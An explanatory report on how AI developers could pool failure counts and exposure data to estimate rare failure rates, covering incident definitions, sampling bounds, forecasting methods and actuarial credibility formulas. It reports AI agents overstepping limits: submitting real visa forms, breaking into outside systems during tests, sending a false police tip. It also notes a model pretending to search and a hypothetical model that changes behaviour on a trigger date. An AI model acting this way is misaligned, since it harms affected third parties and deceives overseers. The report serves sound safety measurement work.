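# Pooling AI incident and evaluation data across developers to estimate rare failure rates

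## What are rare failure rates, and what would pooling data involve?

A failure rate is the number of failures of a defined kind divided by the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for such failures. Road safety statisticians, for example, divide crashes by miles driven. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own, such as by sending messages, running code or filling in forms. A natural measure of their exposure is the number of tasks completed. An agent that fails seriously three times in two million tasks has an observed failure rate of 1.5 per million.

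Rates that low are hard for one company to measure because most companies never observe enough tasks. A possible remedy is pooling, in which several developers combine their failure counts and exposures, and each uses the combined record, the pool, to improve the estimate for its own system. Insurers have long done this with rare claims.

### What counts as a failure

One kind of failure is an agent taking a serious action that nobody authorised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page would not load, the model looked for the real form, found it on the State Department's public website and submitted it. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and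 August, and the department processed none of them. Submitting sensitive forms on real websites is one of four kinds of behaviour described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company judged the real-world impact of all the cases it had found to be minimal.

Whether this was an "incident" depends on the definition. Under the OECD definition, quoted in full in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an AI incident must lead to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is only a "hazard", and the visa applications probably belong in that category. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for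 cases where an agent, without instruction from anybody, does something significant that breaches the rules or safeguards its operator set to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. This counts even if nobody outside feels the effect, and the visa applications fit the description well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" more broadly still, for events that caused harm and events that could have but did not. It also notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

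For counting, an incident is best defined fairly broadly, as an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If a network filter had stopped the model from reaching the State Department's site, the episode would have been a near miss.

Reported failure rates depend on the details of the definition. The agencies exclude actions induced by an adversary, for instance through hidden instructions in a web page the agent reads, because under their definition somebody did instruct the agent. Two developers with identical agents would report different rates if only one applied that exclusion. The rate also depends on what counts as one failure. Twenty visa applications could be counted as twenty failures, or as one fault in a test set-up that repeated twenty times. Either convention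 is defensible, but the members of a pool would have to use the same one.

### What counts as exposure

The denominator is at least as big a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. Anthropic identified three of the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident was found in them in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated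 first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and a closer review of those found no further case as severe.

Dividing incidents by transcripts, and counting each incident once, gives three very different rates:

| Transcripts taken as the exposure | Incidents | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 | 21 |
| 9.2 million flagged for signs of internet access | 4 | 0.43 |
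| 481 million in the widest search | 4 | 0.008 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 2,500. Exposure should include only occasions when the failure could have occurred. The great majority of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so an agent in them had little chance of breaking into a system. The 141,000 are much closer to the right exposure, though incomplete. If one developer sent a pool the first figure and another sent the last, the two would appear to differ enormously in safety even if they were equally safe.

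Failure counts can also be too low, since a developer can report only the failures it notices. Hoefer mentions a false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company detected only in late September. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that agents' failures are often silent, because the agent keeps producing plausible but wrong output instead of crashing. A developer that monitors its agents closely may therefore record a higher failure rate than a careless one.

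### Why one in a million is a lot

Even a failure rate of one per million tasks means 100 failures a month, or more than three a day, for a service that handles 100 million tasks a month. If those failures are misdirected forms, they are a nuisance. But the agencies' examples of control incidents also include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical machinery, and a hundred of those a month would be serious.

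A small company running the same agent on 1,000 tasks a day would wait about 1,000 days on average, nearly three years, for its first failure. A developer that had run the agent on 50,000 tasks before release would expect 0.05 failures, so it would most likely see none. It would also most likely see none if the true rate were ten times lower, and quite possibly none if the rate were ten times higher. Its clean record is evidence about the failure rate, but not enough to tell whether the agent is safe to run at scale.

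### Incidents, near misses and evaluation data

A pool could hold several kinds of data, and they have different strengths.

Incidents from real use are the most direct evidence of the failures that customers, regulators and insurers care about. Developers that keep logs can usually supply the exposure as well. But these incidents are scarce, which is the reason for pooling data.

Near misses are more common than incidents, and safety engineers in other industries value them for that reason. Hoefer argues that an accident reveals what failed once, while near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly. But near misses are an unreliable substitute for incidents. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised payment 50 times per million tasks, and a confirmation step stops 49 of the attempts. Its developer records 49 near misses and one incident. A second developer's agent makes the same 50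 attempts, but a weaker safeguard stops only 40, so that developer records fewer near misses and ten times as many incidents. To convert between near-miss and incident rates, an analyst has to know how well each developer's safeguards work. Companies must also judge what was "foreseeable", and a conscientious company will tend to count more near misses.

Evaluation data are counts of failures and trials from tests that a developer runs. The exposure is known exactly because the developer chose the number of trials. Testers can also stage a dangerous situation thousands of times, even if it might rarely come up in ordinary work. Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices using evaluation scores as a stand-in for the claims data they lack. Developers have to report the trial counts with the results, because two failures in 100 trials is a much higher rate than two in 100,000.

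Evaluations may not resemble real use. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, ran without the safeguards that the company builds into its released models, as is normal for such tests, so a failure rate from them may well overstate the rate for the product. Other tests could understate failure rates if they leave out the broken pages and ambiguous requests that cause agents to fail in practice.

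The categories can overlap. The visa applications and the four intrusions happened during tests but affected real systems. The agencies' definition covers events during development and evaluation as well as use, which seems right. An unplanned escape from a test is an incident, with the test runs as its exposure, while the failures that the test was designed to provoke are evaluation data. Adding them together would produce a total with no sensible denominator.

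### Sharing lessons and sharing counts

Much of the discussion of AI incident reporting concerns accounts of what went wrong. An account of the visa episode, though it covers only one event, would help any engineer who builds form-filling agents. It shows that a broken practice page can lead an agent to look for the real one. Engineers could respond by limiting network access to the practice site, for example, or by instructing the agent to stop when a page fails to load.

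Good accounts of incidents need a lot of detail. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to how developers trained and built a system, to the circumstances of the task, and to errors in how the agent understood or carried it out. They argue that to tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Some of that material is sensitive, and the public databases generally lack it. Other fields have shared comparable material. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which gathered malpractice claims from anaesthesiology, with best practices that helped reduce deaths. Allen (2026) notes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that pilots and air traffic controllers in American aviation file tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year with a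 confidential system that NASA runs.

But nobody can calculate a failure rate from accounts alone. Tens of thousands of reports might come from a dangerous system, or from a safe one with many flights and conscientious pilots. An analyst needs a count of failures and the matching exposure, such as the number of flights, for the same period and under the same definition. An entry in such a pool might record only that one named model version, with its network filter switched on, made 2 unauthorised form submissions to outside websites across 3.1 million completed browser tasks from July to September. An engineer could fix almost nothing with that entry. It contains no customer data or trade secrets about how the agent works, but it does disclose how often the product fails, which a company may guard just as closely.

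Current proposals lean towards describing incidents rather than measuring exposure, the number of tasks in which an incident could have occurred. Trout and colleagues give a preliminary list of fields for a shared incident database, including the type of system, the harm, the estimated losses, root causes and forensic data. The list has no entry for exposure, although an appendix compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. Allen expects that once incidents accumulate by sector and use case, actuaries can begin to estimate base rates, the frequency of each kind of event. This is too optimistic as it stands, because actuaries can't calculate a rate from incidents alone and somebody still has to supply the exposure data.

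### How an insurer would approach it

Actuaries estimate a small insurer's claims rate by averaging its own rate with the rate for the whole market, and they give the insurer's record more weight the more business it has behind it. They call this weight credibility. For example, an insurer that covers 300 bakeries against fire and has had no claims in two years has too little data to conclude that bakeries don't burn. But its customers may be more careful than most, so it shouldn't ignore its own record and charge the market's average price forever. In the United States, much of the data for the market rate comes from statistical agents, which insurance regulators designate to collect insurers' data and report aggregates.

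A developer with 50,000 clean tasks is in much the same position as that insurer. In a pool, its estimated failure rate would start close to the average across all members and move towards its own record as it completed more tasks. This makes sense only to the extent that the members' agents fail at similar rates.

Systematic histories of insurance claims do not yet exist for AI agents, so *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of autonomous agents, uses loss sizes drawn from scenarios.

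### Who the smaller developers are

Pooling matters most to developers with little exposure of their own. Some make smaller models or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others build agents on top of other companies' models. They write the software that connects a model to its tools and sell the result as, for example, an agent that processes invoices. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments, so many products use a model that another company trained.

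Each group lacks some information. The maker of an open-weight model can test it freely but may see little of its use, because customers run it on their own machines. A firm that builds agents can log every task its customers set, but it usually cannot inspect the underlying model, and its provider may replace that model with a newer one. A bank or hospital that only uses an agent is not a developer in this sense, although its logs may contain exposure data that the developer lacks. "Smaller" here refers to exposure rather than headcount, since a ten-person firm with a popular agent can easily log more tasks than a large company logs for its newest product.

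No pool of failure counts and exposures for AI developers was publicly known by early December 2026, although a few companies could have a private arrangement. The closest efforts are partial or only proposed. Trout and colleagues mention that some major insurance brokers have started information-sharing programmes. Their July report recommended that insurers build a shared incident database, and in September Allen was still urging the government to set one up, arguing that no insurer can generate the base rates alone. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. It is therefore still unclear whether a pool could give a smaller developer a failure rate reliable enough to act on, and whether enough developers would share their counts to create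 one.

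## How much can one developer learn from its own tests?

A developer whose agent has never failed can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose each task fails independently with probability p. The chance that n tasks in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so if the true failure rate were above 3/n, the agent would complete all n tasks without failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound, and the shortcut is known as the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, told surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

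For 50,000 clean tasks the bound is 60 per million. This is weak assurance for a service that handles 100 million tasks a month, which could still have 6,000 failures a month. To lower the bound to 1 per million, the developer needs 3 million clean tasks, which takes 300 days at 10,000 tasks a day. It also needs an agent whose true failure rate is well below the bound. An agent that truly fails once per million tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a failure, and even one ten times safer will fail at least once in about a quarter of such trials. A single failure in the 3 million raises the bound to about 1.6 per million.

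A clean record gives little information about how far the true rate is below the bound. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, considers a test with no false positives in 13,000 tries. By the rule of three, as few as 1.7% of its positive results could be correct, but the record is also consistent with all of them being correct.

To estimate the rate itself, a developer has to see some failures. A count of k failures varies by about √k by chance, so its 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k as a share of the count. A 50% margin therefore requires about 15 failures. At one failure per million tasks, that takes about 15 million tasks, or about four years at 10,000 tasks a day. Few models stay in use that long. Even with 15 failures in 15 million tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1.65 failures per million. A 10% margin would take nearly 400 million tasks.

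### Why near-duplicate trials count for less

These figures assume that tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 50,000 tasks are really 500 scenarios that the developer ran 100 times each. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, the developer has only 500 independent trials and the bound is 6,000 per million. Real cases usually fall between this extreme and full independence. To estimate the effective number of independent trials, survey statisticians divide the total number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 50,000 runs count as about 4,600 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 650 per million.

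Small changes in a test's wording can greatly change the failure rate it measures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning, and estimated how often several other models would give a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A developer that ran the original wording 50,000 times would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

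Real tasks can depend on each other too. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes independent tasks and excludes agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools, because those agents need a different kind of model. The twenty visa applications from one faulty test set-up are an example of linked events.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

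The main alternative to pooling is to forecast rare failures from a developer's own tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published the best-known method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour when someone sends it again. Counting failures would not distinguish a query that a model always handles safely from one that goes wrong once in a thousand attempts, if neither failed in the test. A developer can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the query. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the developer can instead calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

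The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all the queries users send. Much of it often comes from a few very risky queries, so the method concentrates on those. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest elicitation probability marks roughly the one-in-1,000 level, and the tenth highest marks the one-in-100 level. The aim is to predict the one-in-100,000 level, but a test of 1,000 queries will probably not include a query that risky.

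Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries with higher scores, and extend the line to rarer queries. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, produces a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel over the other two by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is that it works in the experiments.

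Suppose, as a made-up example, that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−4. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on the plot means that the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 at one in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The method therefore forecasts that the worst query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time (10^−1.78), although no query in the test did so more than 0.01% of the time.

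The main experiments concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword. Another set of experiments used multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model up for work such as sales or medicine. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000, and in one experiment for 500,000.

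The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10× means the estimate is ten times too high or too low. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | Average error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous instructions | 50× | 230× |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous instructions | 6× | 4,500× |
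| Chance of at least one failure, dangerous instructions | 20× | 330× |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choices | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11× | 13,000× |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its errors are large for anyone who has to set a price or a safety limit. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of those about dangerous instructions came within a factor of ten. The figure for forecasts of the highest elicitation probability was 72%. If that covers the same forecasts as the 50× average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

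Forecasts were more accurate when Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was about 1.5×. But this took 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in total. For an agent, each answer is an entire task that may involve hundreds of steps.

### Cheaper ways to measure small probabilities

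Several later methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which the tester draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the real model is to produce it. An answer that the real model would write a thousand times less often counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe variant, measure how often the blends fail, and extrapolate to the original model's failure rate. They tested this on a single small model, and warn that the straight-line trend they rely on may not hold elsewhere.

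*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding such estimates into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The combination could be very useful to a company that controls its own model. But Angell and colleagues' method of importance sampling requires the model's trained parameters, which a firm building agents on another company's model usually doesn't have.

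In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. They work in stages, each time keeping the prompts that gave the most severe answers and generating similar ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach answers as rare as one in a million. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, a computer program generates the prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

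*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a well-defined set of inputs to estimate error rates of 100 to 1,000 per million to within about 1%. It finds that the error rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy still differ by up to 2.4 times. The errors it measures are at least 100 times as common as one-in-a-million failures.

### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often failures will happen in practice, a developer needs inputs like those its users will send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used past ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the team ran the same grader on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million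 conversations from four models, between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. That is far smaller than the typical error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts about dangerous instructions, though the misbehaviour OpenAI forecast was also much more common. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 17 cases per million and observed 352. The gap arose mainly because the replay software differed from the real product.

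Overall, replay was no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as under the previous model. It did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which matter most for a release decision. But the overall result suggests that an established developer's old failure rates are already a good guide to its new ones, whereas a newcomer has no old rates to use.

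The rule of three also limits replay. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. Agents are even harder to replay, because their tasks depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the responses an agent would get from its tools, and a model acting as judge could barely distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a failure never appeared in a simulation of that size, its rate could still be as high as about 56 per million.

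Developers with little traffic could replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×, but the estimates are still useful for common misbehaviour in chatbots. However, WildChat contains no examples of agents processing invoices or filling in forms, and finding no failures in 100,000 conversations only puts an upper bound of 30 per million on the failure rate.

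### Where extrapolation breaks down

Extrapolation works only if the rarest inputs continue the pattern of the ones in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a case where extrapolation failed. It used the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

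The forecast will be too low if the riskiest scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer. It can also be too low if the test happens to leave out a rare kind of input. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a broken web page, as the visa episode did, and the agent does something unauthorised in a tenth of those cases. Its failure rate is then 10 per million. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no broken page, and the scores on the other tasks may not reveal the problem.

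Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation game and about 60 in a test where users try to extract a password. The method is promising, but they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and only someone who can retrain the model can use it.

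Conditions can also change after testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than sampling its answers. More ordinary changes, such as a new tool or a new type of customer, can make a rare failure common.

### What this leaves for a pool

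A large company with its own models and plenty of traffic can learn a lot by itself. By replaying conversations, it can measure failures that occur more than about 5 times per million messages, and it can make rough forecasts of some rarer ones. A small firm that builds agents on someone else's model can learn much less. It can rerun tasks and count failures, but even 50,000 tasks without a failure would not rule out a rate of 60 per million, and the firm lacks the access that more efficient methods require.

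Sixty such firms with no recorded failures would together have 3 million tasks, enough for an upper bound of 1 failure per million tasks if their agents all failed at the same rate. Estimating a rate of 1 per million to within 50% would take 300 firms, or a few much larger ones. A pool of real tasks would also contain more of the unusual situations that a single developer's tests leave out. If a situation comes up once in a million tasks, a firm with 50,000 tasks has a 5% chance of having seen it, while sixty such firms together have a 95% chance.

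A developer's own tests are the only direct evidence about a model that nobody has used yet, and they can reveal that a particular agent is worse than its competitors, so a pool can't replace them. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that outside information is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred in the available data, and that using a cautious upper bound in later calculations can backfire. For example, an insurer that priced the small firm's agent at 60 failures per million would charge sixty times too much if the true rate were 1 per million. A pool could supply a more realistic starting figure.

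## How do actuaries combine a small record with a group's record?

To combine a developer's own record with a pool's average, an actuary would use this formula:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group mean

The credibility factor Z lies between 0 and 1. If a developer has observed 4 failures per million tasks, the group mean is 1 per million, and Z is 0.2, then the estimate is 1.6 per million.

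For rare events, setting Z too high makes the estimates erratic. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (Van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) gives an example from group life insurance. The insurer covers the employees of whole economic sectors, and their yearly chance of death is between 0.01% and 1%. If the insurer sorted sectors by their raw records, a small sector with no deaths would be placed in the best risk group, and one death could move it to the worst.

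Actuaries have two main methods for choosing Z. In the older one, limited-fluctuation credibility, Z depends only on how much data a member of the group has. In the Bühlmann–Straub method, Z also depends on how much the members differ from one another, which makes it much better suited to a pool.

### Limited-fluctuation credibility

American insurers began to cover workplace injuries on a large scale in the 1910s, with little data for setting premiums. Mowbray (1914), in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary*, calculated how many workers an insurer had to observe to get a dependable injury rate. He called an observed rate dependable if it had a high probability of falling within a chosen margin of the true rate. For a 90% probability and a 10% margin, the insurer needed 4,605 workers to measure temporary disability, which he assumed affected 5.5% of workers a year. It needed 448,264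 to measure fatal accidents, at 0.06% a year. The expected number of events is nearly the same in both cases, 254 disabilities and 269 deaths, because a rate's dependability is determined by the number of events rather than the number of workers.

A common modern standard keeps the 90% probability but narrows the margin to 5%. Suppose the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, and its expected value is c. Its standard deviation is then √c. When c is large, the distribution is close to a normal curve, which has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The 5% margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations wide:

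0.05c ≥ 1.645√c, so √c ≥ 32.9 and c ≥ 1,082

A record with at least 1,082 failures gets "full credibility", meaning that Z = 1 and the actuary ignores the group. At one failure per million tasks, a developer that completes 10,000 tasks a day would need almost 300 years to record that many.

Clustered failures raise the standard further. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of OpenActTexts' online actuarial textbook, multiplies the standard by the variance of the count divided by its mean, a ratio that equals 1 for Poisson counts. If every fault caused 20 failures, as the faulty test set-up did with the visa applications, the ratio would be 20 and the standard about 21,600 failures. Estimating the loss cost, the expected claims cost per unit of exposure, also takes more data because claims differ in size. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times their average,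 the standard for Poisson counts rises tenfold, to about 10,800 claims.

For smaller records, actuaries use the square-root rule, which gives a rate based on n failures a weight of Z = √(n/1,082). The rule aims to keep the final estimate from fluctuating more than a fully credible record would. If the variance of the rate is s²/n, weighting it by Z contributes Z²s²/n to the variance of the estimate. Setting this equal to s²/1,082, the variance at full credibility, gives Z² = n/1,082. A developer with 15 failures would get a Z of 0.12.

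This derivation treats the group mean as a fixed number with no error and ignores whether it is a good estimate for the particular developer. An actuary would calculate the same Z for a group of nearly identical agents as for a group whose failure rates differ a hundredfold, although a developer's own record should count for much more in the varied group. The method limits how much the estimates fluctuate, but they can still be far from the true failure rates.

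The rule works especially poorly for records with no failures, because n and Z are then both zero whether the developer has completed 50,000 tasks or 50 million. An actuary can avoid this by using the expected number of failures instead of the observed number, but the expected number depends on the rate the actuary is trying to estimate. Mowbray had the same problem and suggested using the observed rate as a first approximation. He also advised against applying his test to industries such as coal mining and blasting, because the normal curve makes catastrophes look practically impossible.

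### The Bühlmann–Straub method

By the middle of the century American actuaries were also using another formula, Z = V/(V + k), where V is the volume of business and k is a constant. It worked well in practice, but nobody had a fully general proof of it. Academic statistics offered little help, and in 1950 the actuary Arthur Bailey complained that practically all textbook methods treated any knowledge from outside the data as worthless. Mayerson's *A Bayesian View of Credibility* quotes the passage.

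Hans Bühlmann derived the formula in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) without assuming a particular distribution for the claims or for the differences between members. In 1970, he and Erwin Straub extended the model to members with unequal exposures.

In a pool of AI developers, the model would work as follows. Each developer has a true failure rate λ that nobody can observe. The true rates vary around the group mean μ, and their variance τ² is the between-developer variance. A developer with exposure E observes a rate X, which differs from λ by chance. The variance of that chance error is v/E on average, where v is the expected sampling variance for one unit of exposure. The error of the weighted average then has two parts:

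Z × X + (1 − Z) × μ − λ = Z × (X − λ) + (1 − Z) × (μ − λ)

X − λ is the luck in the developer's own record, and μ − λ is the gap between the group mean and the developer's true rate. They are uncorrelated, because luck averages out to zero whatever the true rate is. The expected squared error is therefore

Z²v/E + (1 − Z)²τ²

A larger Z brings in more luck, and a smaller Z brings in more of the gap. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when Zv/E = (1 − Z)τ². Solving for Z gives

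Z = E/(E + K), where K = v/τ²

K is the credibility constant, the exposure at which the developer's own record and the group mean get equal weight. K is large when records are noisy or when developers are alike, and in both cases a developer should rely more on the group mean.

Z reaches 0.9 at an exposure of 9K and 0.99 at 99K, but it never reaches 1. Richman (2026) points out in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* that the weight on the group falls roughly in proportion to 1/E once the exposure is well above K. Doubling the exposure then roughly halves that weight.

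With the best Z, the expected squared error is Z × v/E, which is Z times the error from using the developer's own record alone. A developer with a Z of 0.1 would cut its expected squared error by 90% by using the pool. This assumes that the actuary knows μ, v and τ², but in practice the actuary has to estimate them.

Bühlmann's proof covers every estimator of the form a + bX, a straight-line function of the observed rate. The best choice of a is (1 − b)μ, because any other value would make the estimates too high or too low on average. This makes b the credibility factor. Other kinds of estimator can do better when the actuary knows more about the group. If a pool contained only agents that fail once per million tasks and agents that fail 100 times per million, an estimate of 50 would make little sense for a developer with a long record, who would almost certainly belong to one type or the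 other. But the straight-line version needs only a mean and two variances, and a small pool would hardly have enough data to estimate more than that.

Bühlmann preferred to justify rates with an argument from a colleague, Paul Thyrion, because he did not think a small squared error was enough to justify charging people a particular rate. If an insurer charges each member the claims expected from that member's record, then members with the same record together pay exactly enough to cover their own expected claims. The credibility formula is a straight-line approximation to that charge.

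### The exact answer for Poisson counts

The approximation can be exact for Poisson counts. A Bayesian analyst describes what is known before seeing a developer's record as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the data. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a failure rate λ. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ), its mean is α/β and its variance is α/β².

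If a developer has n failures in exposure E, the Poisson probability of that record is proportional to λ^n × e^(−Eλ). Multiplying it by the prior density gives

λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+E)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + E in place of β. Its mean, the Bayesian estimate of the failure rate, is

(α + n)/(β + E) = E/(β + E) × n/E + β/(β + E) × α/β

The right-hand side is a credibility formula, with n/E as the developer's own rate, α/β as the group mean and β as the credibility constant. The Bühlmann–Straub method gives the same constant. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so v is the average failure rate, α/β. Dividing v by the between-developer variance, α/β², gives K = β. OpenActTexts show that the two approaches also agree for pass-or-fail trials with a beta prior, a model that would suit evaluation data.

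The equivalence means that using the group mean is like adding K units of exposure, with failures at the group's average rate, to the developer's own record. If the developer has had no failures (n = 0), the estimate is α/(β + E), which starts at the group mean and falls as the developer completes more tasks, but never reaches zero.

### A worked example with three vehicle fleets

Suppose three fleets of vehicles pool their crash data. Fleet A has driven 10 million km with 10 crashes, fleet B 5 million km with 10 crashes, and fleet C 5 million km with 2. Together they have 22 crashes in 20 million km, so the group mean is 1.1 crashes per million km. If crash counts are Poisson, v is also 1.1.

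The remaining quantity is the between-fleet variance τ². The actuary can't simply take the variance of the three observed rates, because some of their spread is luck. The standard estimator subtracts the part that luck would produce:

τ² = (S − (r − 1)v)/(T − Q/T)

Here r is the number of fleets, T is the total exposure and Q is the sum of the squared exposures. S measures the observed spread. To calculate it, the actuary squares the difference between each fleet's rate and the group mean, multiplies by the fleet's exposure, and adds up the results:

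S = 10 × (1.0 − 1.1)² + 5 × (2.0 − 1.1)² + 5 × (0.4 − 1.1)² = 6.6

If all three fleets had the same true rate, S would average (r − 1)v = 2.2 by chance alone. The observed S exceeds this by 4.4. The denominator, which adjusts for unequal exposures, is 20 − 150/20 = 12.5. So τ² = 4.4/12.5 = 0.352, and K = 1.1/0.352 = 3.125 million km.

| Fleet | Exposure (million km) | Crashes | Own rate | Z | Estimate |
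|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 1.65 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Fleet B still looks much worse than fleet C, but the gap has shrunk from 1.6 to about 1.0 crashes per million km. The square-root rule would have given A and B weights of only 0.10 each and C a weight of 0.04. A and B would have had the same weight because they had the same number of crashes, even though A drove twice as far.

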